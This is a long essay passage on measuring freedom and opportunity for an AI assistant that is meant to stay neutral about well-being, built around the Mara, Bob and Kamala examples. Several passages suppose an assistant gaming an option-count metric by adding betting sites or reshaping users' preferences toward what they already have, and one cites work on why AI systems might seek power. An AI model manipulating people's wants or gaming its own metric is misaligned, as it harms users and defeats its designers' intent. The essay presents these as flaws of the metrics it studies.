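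There are three ways to resolve the conflict. A moderate perfectionist weakens the first claim by saying that liberals should be neutral about which ways of life are better, but not about the general outlook we use to distinguish them. An extreme anti-perfectionist abandons the second claim and measures only quantity. Garnett proposes a compromise in which the reasons for neutrality count against relying entirely on one way of classifying options, but don't rule it out. He would therefore measure non-specific value by variety and quantity together. Adding specific value gives a measure with three parts, whose weights again depend on how strong the reasons for neutrality are. Garnett thinks philosophers can settle that only by arguing about those reasons.

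This is a reasonable compromise for a state that wants to be neutral about many disputes but not all of them. It is less suitable for an assistant whose designer wants to take no side about well-being. The quantity part should protect people who classify options in unusual ways, but we can't count options until we decide what counts as one.

Garnett doesn't say how to combine the parts. Suppose the designer adds them up, with a weight of $w$ for each similarity class and a weight of 1 for each option. Without specific value, P scores $7 + 2w$, R scores $5 + 2w$ and Q scores $3 + 3w$, so Q comes first if $w$ is greater than 4. But if we leave out the pottery class, Q has only two options in two classes and scores $2 + 2w$, which is 5 points less than P for any value of $w$. The assistant would then choose the choir over the television channels only if its specific value exceeded theirs by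 more than 5 points. A hedonist would base those points on how much Mara would enjoy singing, a desire theorist on how much she wants to sing, and an objective-list theorist on the friends she might make.

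## Worthless options and whose preferences supply the weights

Sen compares a person who has three good options with one who has three dreadful ones. Counting options would rate them equally free, which he finds odd. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) quotes his example with a single option in each case. In the first case he may hop home from the office on one leg but not walk, and in the second he may walk but not hop. He wants to walk, so he thinks it would be absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom in the first case as in the second.

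*Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) discusses someone with twelve equally good options who gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. It quotes Pattanaik and Xu's view that even people who value freedom for its own sake would not normally call this an increase in freedom. The cardinality ranking, which counts options, nevertheless ranks the set of thirteen above the set of twelve.

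A scholar who only wants to describe how free people are might accept a measure that counts bad options, but an assistant that maximizes the number of options cannot. It looks for the options that are easiest to add, and bad ones are often easy to add. Taking Mara to a choir requires transport and willing singers, whereas betting sites pay to attract customers. Without a filter, giving her access to four betting sites counts as a benefit, and giving her access to forty counts as a larger one.

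### Excluding, discounting and penalizing

The designer could give the betting sites a weight of zero, which excludes them, or a low positive weight, or a negative weight. Suppose each of the other evenings has a weight of 1, so Q scores 3 if we count the pottery class.

| Weight of each betting site | Reading and 4 sites | Reading and 40 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
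| −1 | −3 | −39 |

A low weight works only while there are few bad options. Ten betting sites at 0.1 each are worth as much as the choir, and an assistant that can install sites for free will keep installing them. Excluding bad options prevents this. A negative weight also prevents it, but it violates monotonicity and gives the assistant a reason to remove options. If Mara already had a betting site that she never opened, removing it would raise her score by 1, as much as adding the choir would. That increase is hard to justify on any of the three theories of well-being unless she might one day use the site, and then the penalty should depend on how likely she is to use it.

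Barberà and colleagues report a theorem of Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy that gives conditions under which each option has a weight and we can rank option sets by adding the weights up. The same ranking must apply to everybody, a set must always offer more freedom than any smaller set inside it, and merely reallocating options among people must not make everyone freer. The condition on smaller sets makes every weight positive, so we can't exclude a worthless option by giving it a weight of zero. The theorem also doesn't help anyone decide whether the choir should have a weight of 1 or 10.

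The weights must therefore come from somewhere else. Robert Sugden's *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998) describes opportunity and preference satisfaction as rival standards for judging social arrangements. Even so, many proposals for weighting opportunities use somebody's preferences.

### The person's own preferences

The obvious choice is to take the weights from Mara's own preferences. She once wanted to sing more than anything, but after years without a way of getting to a choir she has come to prefer reading. Of four ways to spend an evening, she now ranks reading first, followed by singing in the choir, watching a television channel and using a betting site.

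The indirect utility ranking, which compares sets by their best member, uses only this information. Foster turns the ranking into a score by counting the possible options that a set's best member beats or ties with. The set of all four evenings scores 4, because reading beats the other three and ties with itself. The score falls to 3 if reading is removed, but stays at 4 if the choir, the channel and the betting site are removed instead.

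This ranking answers Sen's objection without requiring an outsider to judge what is good for Mara. A set of three dreadful options is only as good as the least dreadful one, and adding a worse fourth makes no difference. But, like the economist's way of valuing a budget set, the ranking makes every unchosen option worthless. The betting site and the choir are both worthless to Mara because she prefers her book, so the ranking doesn't distinguish bad options from good ones that she happens not to choose.

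Isaiah Berlin also noticed that if being free means being able to do what one wants, a person can become freer by wanting less, and a slave who gives up every wish that his master would frustrate is perfectly free. When Mara still preferred singing but could only read, her set scored 3. Her change of heart raised the score to 4, just as taking her to the choir would have. An assistant that can influence what people want could get the highest possible score for all its users by persuading them to prefer what they already have.

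Economists and philosophers call Mara's new ranking an *adaptive preference*. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. The ban removed the option he used to rank highest, but by his new preferences he has lost nothing. According to Costella, most political philosophers would deny that he is just as free as before.

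The example is less damaging if the ranking is supposed to measure well-being. Bob can't make himself freer by giving up on medicine, but he might well make himself better off. A hedonist will agree if Bob enjoys farming more once he has stopped wishing he were a doctor. A desire theorist who counts only actual desires will agree because Bob now gets what he wants. An objective-list theorist may think medicine offered Bob more achievement, in which case he has lost something, however content he is. So the common intuition about Bob's freedom can't settle how the weights should treat his well-being.

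A theory of actual desires fits actual preferences best of the three theories, though not perfectly. Costella works with *all-things-considered preferences*, which reflect everything a person cares about. Mara might prefer spending the evening with a sick neighbour to anything else, without thinking it would be the best evening for her. Parfit's desire theorist would not count this preference toward her well-being, for the same reason that he ignores the desire for a stranger's recovery.

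### What a reasonable person might want

In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed using the preferences that a reasonable person might have in someone's position. There may be many of these, and they need not include the person's own. Jones and Sugden call an option *significant* in a set if at least one reasonable preference ordering ranks it strictly above every other option in the set. On their account, adding an insignificant option doesn't increase freedom.

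This would protect Bob, since wanting to be a doctor is still reasonable after he has stopped wanting it. It also gives unchosen options some value. But Jones and Sugden proved that their proposal has a drawback. Suppose every reasonable person would prefer the choir to a betting site.

1. Adding the choir to {betting} adds a significant option, so {choir, betting} ≻ {betting}.
2. Neither {betting} nor {choir} offers any choice. If all such sets tie, then {betting} ~ {choir}.
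3. Adding the betting site to {choir} adds an insignificant option, so {choir, betting} ~ {choir}.

By transitivity, {choir, betting} offers more freedom than {choir}, which contradicts step 3. So we have to give up at least one of the three principles.

Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, use reasonable preferences to rank sets of options. Barberà and colleagues describe two of these rankings. The simpler one scores a set $A$ by the number of options in $M(A)$, the set of options in $A$ that are best according to at least one reasonable ordering. Suppose that some reasonable people in Mara's position put reading first and others put the choir first, but all put television third and betting last. The set of four evenings then scores 2, because only reading and the choir count.

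That seems right, but the same rule gives {betting} a score of 1, since a lone option is always the best in its set. It also gives {choir, betting} a score of 1, so an assistant gets no credit for offering the choir to somebody who could only gamble. The rule also doesn't answer Sen's original objection. If reasonable people disagree about which of three dreadful options is the least bad, all three count, and the set ties with a set of three good ones.

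Pattanaik and Xu's other ranking corrects this by comparing the two sets directly. Before counting, we remove any option from either set if every reasonable person would find something strictly better in the other. All three dreadful options are then removed, and the good set ranks higher by three to zero. Similarly, {choir, betting} ranks above {betting} by one to zero. But {choir} now ranks above {betting} too, so the ranking violates the principle that all single options tie.

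The main objection is that somebody has to decide whose preferences are reasonable. Barberà and colleagues point out that Jones and Sugden take the set of reasonable orderings as given. Costella lists several ways to choose the set, such as using the preferences a person might have in the future, those of her social group, or those that enough people in her society hold. If enough people put gambling first, the betting sites count. If the designer excludes gamblers as unreasonable, she needs a reason, most likely that losing one's savings is bad for people. The filter could also exclude what somebody wants most. For example, it might give no weight to counting grass, the only thing Rawls's grass-counter wants to do.

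Reasonable preferences differ from idealized desires in whose desires matter. On an idealized desire theory, what matters is what Mara herself would want if she knew more. A reasonable person in her position is somebody else, who may have different tastes. A reasonable preference also need not be about the person's own good. For example, it is reasonable to give a kidney to a stranger, which may be bad for the donor on all three theories.

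The filter may not be intended to measure what is good for people. One reason for valuing freedom, which goes back to Mill, is that making choices develops our faculties. Choosing between a good apple and a rotten one does little to develop them because the answer is obvious, so a follower of Mill discounts the rotten apple whether or not eating it would do any harm. Sugden argues that for the same reason an excellent option can reduce the scope for significant choice. If three options are hard to choose between and we add a fourth that is obviously better, the choice becomes easy. A helper who cared about Mara's well-being would normally want to add the fourth option anyway.

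### The values behind a preference

Constanze Binder derives what is reasonable from the person's own deeper values, to avoid having an outsider decide it. As Costella summarizes her 2019 proposal, one option is ranked above another only if none of the person's values or identities ranks the first lower. This usually leaves some pairs unranked. The person's reasonable preferences are all the complete rankings that agree with this partial one.

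Suppose Bob values both healing people and working outdoors. The first favours medicine and the second favours farming, so the partial ranking leaves the two careers unranked and can be completed with either one on top. Both careers therefore count before the ban on medicine, and only farming counts after it. Even if Bob's overall preference has adapted and he now says he would rather farm, his loss still shows because he values healing as much as he did before.

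Costella objects that people may not know how each of their values ranks their options, and that it is hard for anyone else to find out. Values can also adapt to circumstances. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer, in a society that removes this option because it considers the job unsuitable for women. If Jill had grown up sharing that opinion, she might have no values that favour engineering, and Binder's method would then not detect a loss.

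Costella thinks that we can manage with little more than all-things-considered preferences if we use them to measure the value of freedom for *self-expression*. By rejecting an alternative, a person can show what she cares about. On this account, an unchosen option adds to the value of a set if it meets three conditions:

- The person can compare it with her best option.
- She is not indifferent between the two.
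- It is not *dominatedly worse*, meaning that at least one of her concerns does not rank it below her best option.

If medicine were still open to Bob, he could express his love of the outdoors by turning it down. So the set with both careers is more valuable to him than the set with only farming, even after his preferences have adapted, as long as his wish to heal people still has some weight. The choir likewise adds to Mara's set if her love of company gives her a reason to join, even though she prefers to read, but the betting site adds nothing if everything she cares about counts against it.

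This answers Berlin's problem well for someone who wants to measure freedom. It is less neutral about well-being, because it assumes that being able to express oneself through choice is valuable. For a hedonist, the value of turning down the choir would depend on whether Mara enjoys doing so.

### Objective values

The designer could avoid preferences by weighting options according to how valuable they really are. Charles Taylor gave the best-known argument for this in 1979, using a real case much like that of the two towns. Communist Albania had abolished religion but had few traffic lights, and Taylor thought it ridiculous to call Albanians freer than Londoners because they had fewer lights to stop at. Kramer's weights for overall freedom follow the same idea. Martha Nussbaum goes further by listing ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and affiliation with other people.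 She thinks every government should secure these for its citizens up to some threshold.

The simplest rule is again to add up the weights, $\sum_{x \in A} w(x)$. Suppose a list of goods gives reading a weight of 3 for knowledge, the choir 5 for friendship and achievement, television 1 and betting 0. The set of four evenings scores 9. This table shows how much removing any one evening would lower the score.

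| Evening removed | Plain count | Mara's preferences | Reasonable preferences | Objective weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Choir | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Television | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Betting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three sources of weights all exclude the betting site, but they imply different choices for the assistant. On Mara's own preferences, P, Q and R tie, since nothing in any of them is better than her book. On the simpler rule for reasonable preferences, Q comes first even without the pottery class, because the choir is the only usable addition that a reasonable person might put first. Without the pottery class, P scores $3 + 6 = 9$ on the objective weights and Q scores $3 + 5 = 8$, because the designer thinks the choir is worth five channels and P adds six.

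A major advantage of objective weights is that they don't change when people lower their expectations. Bob's medical career and Jill's engineering career keep the same weight after they have given up on them. But to assign the weights, the designer has to know what is worth doing, so she ends up writing part of a list of goods. Even a partial list isn't neutral, because a hedonist will object to a list of only five items if it includes knowledge and leaves out watching television for fun.

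Objective weights are not quite the same as an objective-list theory of well-being. Taylor and Kramer ask how significant a freedom is, and the freedom to worship could be significant for an atheist who gains nothing from it. Nussbaum presents her list as a basis for political principles that people with different views of the good life can share. Her approach resembles Rawls's later defence of primary goods and has the same limitation for Mara's designer.

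Foster reports Sen's definition of capabilities as freedoms to achieve what people "value and have reason to value". The definition gives two sources of weights, which can conflict. Bob had reason to value medicine after he had stopped valuing it, and the grass-counter values something that he may have no reason to value. If both conditions are necessary, a career in medicine has no weight for Bob and counting grass has none for the grass-counter. If either condition is sufficient, both options have weight, and betting sites may also have weight for a keen gambler.

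None of these sources matches hedonism, because people may prefer an option, find it reasonable or judge it worthwhile without enjoying it. The designer could make a list with pleasure as its only entry, which is how Fletcher classifies hedonism, but then she would be siding with the hedonist.

### Why preferences and freedom are hard to combine

Gravel (1998), in *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice*, shows that it is hard to consistently combine a preference-based judgment of what a person gets with a separate measure of her freedom. He considers people who care about the set they choose from as well as what they choose, and treats one set as offering more freedom than another when it contains everything in the other and more. He proves that such preferences can be transitive only if freedom has no intrinsic importance.

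To illustrate the conflict, suppose Mara will read a book no matter what else she could do, and she would rather choose the book from a larger set of options than from a smaller set contained in it. When neither set contains the other, she cares only about what she ends up doing.

1. Neither of {reading, choir} and {reading, betting} contains the other, so reading is equally good from either.
2. The same is true of {reading, betting} and {reading, choir, television}.
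3. By transitivity, reading from {reading, choir} is as good as reading from {reading, choir, television}.
4. But the larger of these sets contains the smaller, so reading from it should be better.

The 1994 version of *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* adds that "better than" can remain transitive without further assumptions. As in Mara's case, "equally good" is the relation that fails to be transitive.

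Barberà and colleagues think the theorem is less serious than it looks, because Gravel lets two sets differ in freedom only when one contains the other. If we measured freedom by counting options, {reading, choir, television} would offer more than {reading, betting}, and step 2 would fail. Counting removes the contradiction, but it again gives a betting site the same weight as a choir.

Other economists have combined the number of options with the quality of the best one. Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen, for example, characterize rules that score a set of options by adding $\lambda_1$ times the number of all possible options that its best one beats or ties with to $\lambda_2$ times the number of options in the set. Suppose Mara still liked the choir best of all 13 evenings and reading second best. P would score $12\lambda_1 + 7\lambda_2$ and Q, with the pottery class, $13\lambda_1 + 3\lambda_2$.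 Q comes first only if $\lambda_1$ is more than four times $\lambda_2$, and the rule doesn't determine either weight.

Potoms and Lauwers avoid this trade-off with their *indirect-utility-indifference rule*, which ranks sets by their best option and breaks ties by how many equally good best options each set contains. The person with twelve equally good options therefore gains nothing from the option of being beheaded, but loses something if one of the twelve disappears. If she is never indifferent between two options, the rule gives the same ranking as indirect utility, so freedom matters only among options she likes equally.

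Costella takes the opposite view. She argues that if a person would happily toss a coin between two options, having both adds nothing to her self-expression. Potoms and Lauwers count only ties for first place, whereas Costella excludes those ties and counts options that are worse overall but better in some respect. If Mara likes twelve songs equally and more than anything else, Potoms and Lauwers' rule counts all twelve, while on Costella's view the other eleven add nothing to the first. Both approaches start from Mara's preferences, so even a designer who is certain that Mara's desires should supply the weights still has to decide why she values freedom.

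### Excluding only what nobody could want

A defender of neutrality might accept that weighting every option is controversial but insist that a minimal filter is not. The assistant would exclude options that nobody could want, such as being beheaded at dawn, and count all others equally.

The proposal works well for beheading, which brings no pleasure, satisfies nobody's desires in normal circumstances and is on no objective list of goods. Adherents of all three theories can agree that adding it as an option does not benefit anyone who already has something better to do.

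But very few options are like this. Somebody might hop home on one leg for a dare, and betting sites exist because people want to bet. So the filter lets all four through, and R still has five options. The designer might reply that people want to bet but nobody wants to lose their savings. Whether the filter excludes the sites then depends on whether the designer describes the option as "betting" or as "losing one's savings". Even the second description might not exclude them, since a person with religious reasons for being poor could welcome the loss.

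She could make the filter stricter by excluding whatever *Mara* could not want, which is roughly what Costella's condition about dominated worseness does. This would exclude the betting sites if everything Mara cares about counts against them. But it would also exclude the pleasures that Fletcher's ascetic avoids, if nothing he cares about favours them, though a hedonist thinks they are good for him. If the grass-counter cares only about grass, the filter would exclude mathematics, which an objective-list theorist may consider his best option. A filter based on what a particular person could want therefore favours desire theories.

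Some desire theorists might not accept it either. Costella discusses Chris, who would never eat steak. He prefers noodles with tofu because of sustainability, concern for animals and his taste in food. But where most people eat meat, having steak on the menu lets him take a stand by refusing it. Costella replies that the steak has this value only because of what other people want, and that Chris wouldn't miss it in a society without meat-eaters. If that is right, the designer can't tell whether an option is worthless to Chris without knowing what other people want.

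The filter that excludes only what nobody could want is therefore the most neutral one, but it removes almost nothing that an assistant is likely to offer. Mara's six television channels pass it because plenty of people like television. Every remaining option counts equally, so P still comes first.

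## Averaging over many possible preferences

Each source of weights for Mara's options gives special authority to somebody's view of what is worth doing, whether hers, a reasonable person's or the designer's. A helper could instead ask how well a set of options would serve many different views. Sugden argues for a measure of this kind in *Measuring Opportunity*. He points out that people often lack stable or consistent preferences, and he would measure a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, not just the ones she has. This is probably the most promising route to neutrality, because a helper can use information about what people want without deciding who is right.

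### Agreement between preferences

Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, develops a cautious version that starts with a collection of preferences a person might turn out to have. One set of options offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if, under every preference in the collection, its best option is at least as good as the other's. It offers more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one of those preferences.

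Foster illustrates this with Kamala, who loves Bollywood films. On some nights she scores a film by its dance scenes minus its fight scenes, and on other nights she does the reverse.

| Film | On a dance night | On a fight night |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |

She ranks the films in opposite orders in her two moods, so no film is better than another in both. But in either mood, having both the dance film and the fight film is better than having only the balanced one, since she can then get 5 instead of 0 on a dance night and 3 instead of 0 on a fight night. This assumes she knows her mood before she picks a film.

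Mara's preferences may also change with her mood. When she wants company, she ranks the choir first, then reading, television and betting. When she is tired, she ranks television first, then reading, the choir and betting. P offers more effective freedom than R because she prefers television to her book when she is tired, but never prefers betting to it. Q also offers more than R because she prefers the choir to her book when she wants company. If she likes all six television channels equally, one would serve her as well as six. So unlike the plain count, Foster's ranking gives no credit for near-copies or for options that Mara would never choose. However, it doesn't rank P against Q, because each is better in one of her moods.

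We can rank even fewer sets against each other if we admit more preferences. If Mara might also be a keen gambler, neither P nor Q offers more effective freedom than R, because R would be best for a gambler. If we admit every possible ordering, any option missing from a set might be her favourite, so we can rank two sets only when one contains the other, as in the dominance argument.

### From agreement to a count

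Foster says that his approach can also generate the cardinality ranking. Effective freedom doesn't generate it alone, because admitting every ordering leaves most sets unranked. Foster describes two additional steps, either of which is enough to produce the ranking.

One approach is to count the options in a set's *effective opportunity set*. This contains every possible option that the set can match or beat under all the admitted preferences, whether or not the option is in the set. If we admit every ordering, the only options a set always matches or beats are its own members, so the effective opportunity set is the set itself and this is the same as counting the set's options. If we admit only one preference, the count gives the indirect utility ranking.

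Between these extremes, the count depends on the list of possible evenings. Suppose we admit every ordering of Mara's 13 evenings that puts the betting sites below reading. Reading then matches or beats all four sites, so they belong to the effective opportunity set of P, Q and R alike. P scores $7 + 4 = 11$, Q scores $3 + 4 = 7$ with the pottery class, and R scores $1 + 4 = 5$, the same as reading alone. R is now last, as it should be. But if we also require every admitted preference to treat the six channels as equally good, a single channel matches all six. Adding one channel to Mara's reading then raises her score by six, whereas adding the choir raises it by one. The assistant no longer has a reason to install the other five channels, but it still gets credit for them.

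Foster's other step comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought that a useful concept of freedom must let us compare any two sets. Building on David Kreps's work on preference for flexibility, Arrow gives each possible preference a probability and a numerical utility function, then averages over the preferences.

### The expected-maximum formula

If $p_i$ is the probability of preference $i$, and $u_i(x)$ is how good option $x$ is according to it, the value of a set $A$ is

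$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i \max_{x \in A} u_i(x).$$

We find the value of the best option in the set under each preference, then average these values. If Kamala's two moods are equally likely, each of the three films scores 0 on its own. The dance film and the fight film together score $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 4$, and adding the balanced film leaves the score at 4 because she would never choose it.

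Several measures that looked like rivals are special cases of this formula:

1. *One preference.* If a single preference has probability 1, then $V(A) = \max_{x \in A} u(x)$. This is the indirect utility ranking.
2. *One preference per option.* Let there be $n$ possible options and $n$ equally likely preferences, each of which gives a different option a utility of 1 and everything else 0. A preference adds $1/n$ if its favourite is in the set and nothing otherwise, so $V(A) = |A|/n$. This is the plain count, divided by a constant.
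3. *One preference per attribute.* Let each preference care only whether an option has a certain attribute, such as offering company. It adds its weight to the total if anything in the set has the attribute. This is the multi-attribute diversity measure.

For example, Mara might be equally likely to want only a story, only company, only a skill or only excitement. P satisfies one of these four preferences, R two and Q three, so the sets score $1/4$, $1/2$ and $3/4$ respectively. The order is the same as when we gave each attribute a weight of 1.

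We can also turn any preference into attributes. Suppose the choir is worth 5 to Mara, reading 3, television 1 and betting 0. We give a weight of 1 to the attribute "at least as good as television", 2 to "at least as good as reading" and 2 to "at least as good as the choir". A set with only reading and television has the first two attributes, so it scores 3, the value of its best option. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, credits Nehring and Puppe with showing that the two approaches are formally equivalent, and extends the result to sets of lotteries.

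### What a plain count assumes

For a plain count to measure the expected benefit to Mara, as in the second special case, a designer would have to believe that she is equally likely to have any of 13 sets of preferences. In each set, she cares about a different evening and is completely indifferent between the other 12. In one of them, she cares only about the fourth betting site and gets nothing from the other three.

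Another assumption also leads to counting. Foster derives the same ranking by treating all preference orderings as equally likely and setting an option's utility to the number of options it beats or ties with. Without orderings that contain ties, P scores 12.25 on average, R 11.67 and Q 10.5. Foster says this derivation reveals how unrealistic the cardinality ranking's implicit assumptions are. A plain count doesn't avoid guessing what Mara may want, since it leads to the same advice as one of these very strange guesses.

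A defender of counting could deny that she is guessing. Sher stresses that mathematically equivalent measures can need different information. To average over preferences, we need to know how likely and how strong they are. To add up attributes, we may instead have to judge how important it is to be *able* to bring each one about. Sher imagines Ann, who is so loyal to her government that she would certainly never criticize it. The expected-maximum formula gives no value to her freedom to criticize it, but taking that freedom away seems wrong.

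Sher therefore combines the two kinds of value in a weighted average, $\alpha \times$ instrumental value $+ (1-\alpha) \times$ intrinsic value. This average also has the form of an expected maximum, but some of its preferences belong to a hypothetical person who exercises freedoms that Ann never would. The 13 single-minded Maras could be hypothetical in the same way. Counting would then amount to judging that access to each evening matters equally, and a hedonist will reject that judgment if access makes no difference to anyone's pleasure. So the defender must rely on either an implausible forecast or a premise that fails the premise test.

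### Power as an average over goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues used much the same idea to define power. Apart from some rescaling, an agent's power in a situation is the best total reward it could obtain from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. If the agent makes only one choice, this is the expected-maximum formula. They wanted to know why AI systems with many different goals might all seek power, and for that they did not need to assume that power is good for whoever has it.

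Their definition does not specify the distribution, and the ranking depends on it. If the reward for each of Mara's evenings is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of $k$ evenings is worth $k/(k+1)$ on average. P scores 0.88, R 0.83 and Q 0.75, which is the same order as the count. But if the six channels are so alike that they always have the same reward, P has only two independent rewards, and its score falls to 0.67, the same as for reading and the choir.

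Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about which goal on its wide list a person has, but it ranks situations as if it believed every goal equally likely. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the robot's measure of her power can be read this way. With $N$ goals, her power is $\log_2 N$ plus the base-2 logarithm of an average over the goals, where each goal contributes her chance of achieving it raised to the measure's exponent $\zeta$. If each of Mara's 13 evenings is a goal, P gives her $\log_2 13 + \log_2 \tfrac{7}{13} = 3.70 - 0.89 = 2.81$ bits, as before.

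Ruiz-Serra and Heitzig's paper also shows how much a goal-based measure can differ from empowerment. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot lets her flip any of seven switches but blocks all four goals. Another freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she has.

| | Switches | Help with goals |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable histories | $8^3 = 512$ | $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ |
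| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Chance of reaching her goal | 0 | 1 |

This is a strong objection to empowerment if the four goals are the right ones. But if we add seven more goals, one for flipping each switch, she can reach seven of the eleven goals with the first robot and only four with the second. Most of us would leave the switches off the list because we think nobody cares about them, which is a judgment about what people want.

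Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between a robot that ignores people's actual goals and one that tries to infer them. The robot would start out not knowing a person's goals, update a probability for each possible goal as it watched the person, and use those probabilities to take a weighted average instead of a plain sum. This might help Mara if she often asked about choirs. But the robot would still need initial probabilities, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen set of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

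### Two even-handed priors

A *prior* is a set of probabilities that we assign before we have evidence about a particular person. The obvious way to be neutral is to choose an even-handed one. Here are two, with the pottery class among the evenings that Mara might want but not among those she can reach:

| Prior over Mara's goals | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants one particular evening, and all 13 are equally likely | 54% | 15% | 38% |
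| She wants company or an evening alone, and both are equally likely | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The percentages are her chances of getting what she wants. The first prior treats evenings equally, and the second treats company and solitude equally. P is well ahead on the first, but Q gives her twice P's chance on the second. Both priors meet a condition from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, that every possible course of events should fulfil exactly one goal. If we replaced company and solitude with excitement and calm, R would come first.

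Averaging the priors doesn't help, because we would have to decide how much weight to give each. P ranks first if the prior over evenings gets more than about 57% of the weight, and otherwise Q does. Foster points out that if we instead accept only the comparisons that hold for every set of probabilities, we are left with exactly those of effective freedom. The assistant would then again be unable to choose between P and Q. He also mentions using a limited range of probabilities, but someone would have to set the limits.

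### Admitting the theories themselves

Even a perfect prior over Mara's preferences would suit a desire theorist best, because the formula counts getting what she prefers as the benefit. Sher notes that the view that each person is sovereign over her own good is a substantive ethical thesis, and that some philosophers deny it. A defender of neutrality can reply that the admitted rankings need not all be preferences. They could include a hedonist's ranking of Mara's evenings, a desire theorist's and an objective-list theorist's. Suppose the three theorists give these scores:

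| Evening | Pleasure | Desire satisfaction | Goods on a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Television | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Choir | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Betting | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The best available scores are 6, 6 and 5 with P; 5, 8 and 9 with Q; and 4, 6 and 5 with R. So P and Q each offer more effective freedom than R. This result goes beyond the dominance argument, and nobody had to decide which theory is true or compare pleasure with friendship. But the assistant had to evaluate every evening on every theory, so it no longer measures a set without ranking its contents. There may also be more than three rankings to satisfy, since hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists each disagree among themselves.

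P and Q remain unranked because the hedonist favours P and the other two favour Q. We could choose between them using the expected-maximum formula. With equal weights, Q would win by 22 to 17 before we divide by three. But P would win if hedonism had more than 75% of the weight and the other theories shared the rest equally.

The scale of the scores also matters. If the hedonist multiplied all her scores by ten, her ranking of the evenings would be the same, but P would now win by 71 to 67. To rule this out, we need to know how much pleasure equals a given amount of satisfied desire in value, and none of the theories includes this comparison. Foster acknowledges that having to agree on utilities and probabilities can be a practical drawback of Arrow's approach. This is a bigger problem when the utilities come from rival theories of what is good for people.

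Averaging was supposed to stop the result from depending on how we count evenings. The result still depends on this if we use only each theory's order, which might seem fairer, and score an evening by how many evenings it beats or ties with. If we leave out the pottery class and list television as one evening, Q wins by 20 to 19. If we list the six channels separately, P wins by 34 to 30, because the hedonist's favourite now ties with the five other channels.

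The formula also assumes that Mara will choose the best evening according to whichever theory is true. That assumption is reasonable for Kamala, who knows her mood when she picks a film, but Mara won't find out which theory is true before she decides what to do tonight. Foster discusses a similar case where Kamala has to pick a film before she knows her mood. The balanced film could then be worth having because it is safe, although it adds nothing if she can wait until she knows her mood.

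In Mara's case, it makes more sense to predict what she will do and ask how good that is on each theory. If she follows her desires, she will read with P or R and go to the choir with Q. Q then gives her 5, 8 and 9 on the three theories, while P and R each give her 4, 6 and 5, so all three theorists can agree on Q without any weights or common scale. Their agreement depends on facts about Mara and the choir, not on the number of options.

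The theorists won't always agree, even about a choice they can all predict. The woman who takes the prestigious job loses 3 units of pleasure and gains 4 units of desire satisfaction. A helper deciding whether to tell her about the job still needs to know how much weight to give each theory and how to compare their units.

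## Which options a particular person can reach

A helper who predicts that Mara will go to the choir assumes that she can get there. She can't get to the pottery class because of the stairs. Other obstacles are harder to see. Suppose Mara is entitled to a mobility benefit that would pay for taxis, but has never heard of it. Another woman, Ruth, might have a train ticket, a free afternoon and a sister who would love to see her, but she might be unable to make the trip because she has agoraphobia, a fear of public places that can keep people at home for years.

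There are at least three standards for deciding whether an option is available to someone:

- *Permission:* nobody prevents her from taking it.
- *Means:* she also has the body, resources and circumstances for it.
- *Effective reach:* she also knows of it and could bring herself to do it.

| | Permission | Means | Effective reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's pottery class | Yes | No | No |
| Mara's unknown benefit | Yes | Yes | No |
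| Ruth's train journey | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

### Permission and means

The pottery class may not even meet the permission standard, since somebody built the stairs. Schmidt discusses Matthew Kramer's view that a constraint makes a person unfree if some human action caused it. On that view the builders made Mara unfree to attend, but they didn't if only intentional constraints count. Schmidt rejects both views. Against the causal view, he describes a man who can't play tennis because he slipped on a wet leaf and broke his ankle. A street lamp had deflected the leaf so that it landed under his foot, so on this view the people who put up the lamp made him unfree to play. These distinctions may help us decide who is to blame, but Mara's assistant only needs to know that she can't get up the stairs.

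Permission is also useless for counting options. Nobody is preventing Mara from jumping from the Moon to Jupiter, and Schmidt, following Kramer, points out that everyone has infinitely many freedoms of this kind. If Mara already had infinitely many options, an assistant could not increase the number by adding a choir. Schmidt therefore argues that being free to do something requires being able to do it. One of his reasons is that options protect us against changes in our preferences, which they can do only if we can take them.

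Adherents of all three theories of well-being can agree to count only the options a person has the means to reach, rather than all those she is permitted to take. A class that Mara can't attend gives her no pleasure, doesn't satisfy her wish to make pots and doesn't develop her skills. It might still matter to her that the class welcomes wheelchair users, but the benefit of being welcome doesn't depend on the pottery.

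### Capability sets and conversion factors

Sen's capability approach is the best-known attempt to describe what people can do with their means. He calls the things a person does or is, such as riding a bicycle or being literate, her *functionings*. Her *capability set* contains the combinations of functionings she could achieve. An evening at the choir, for example, might combine singing, being in company and getting home safely.

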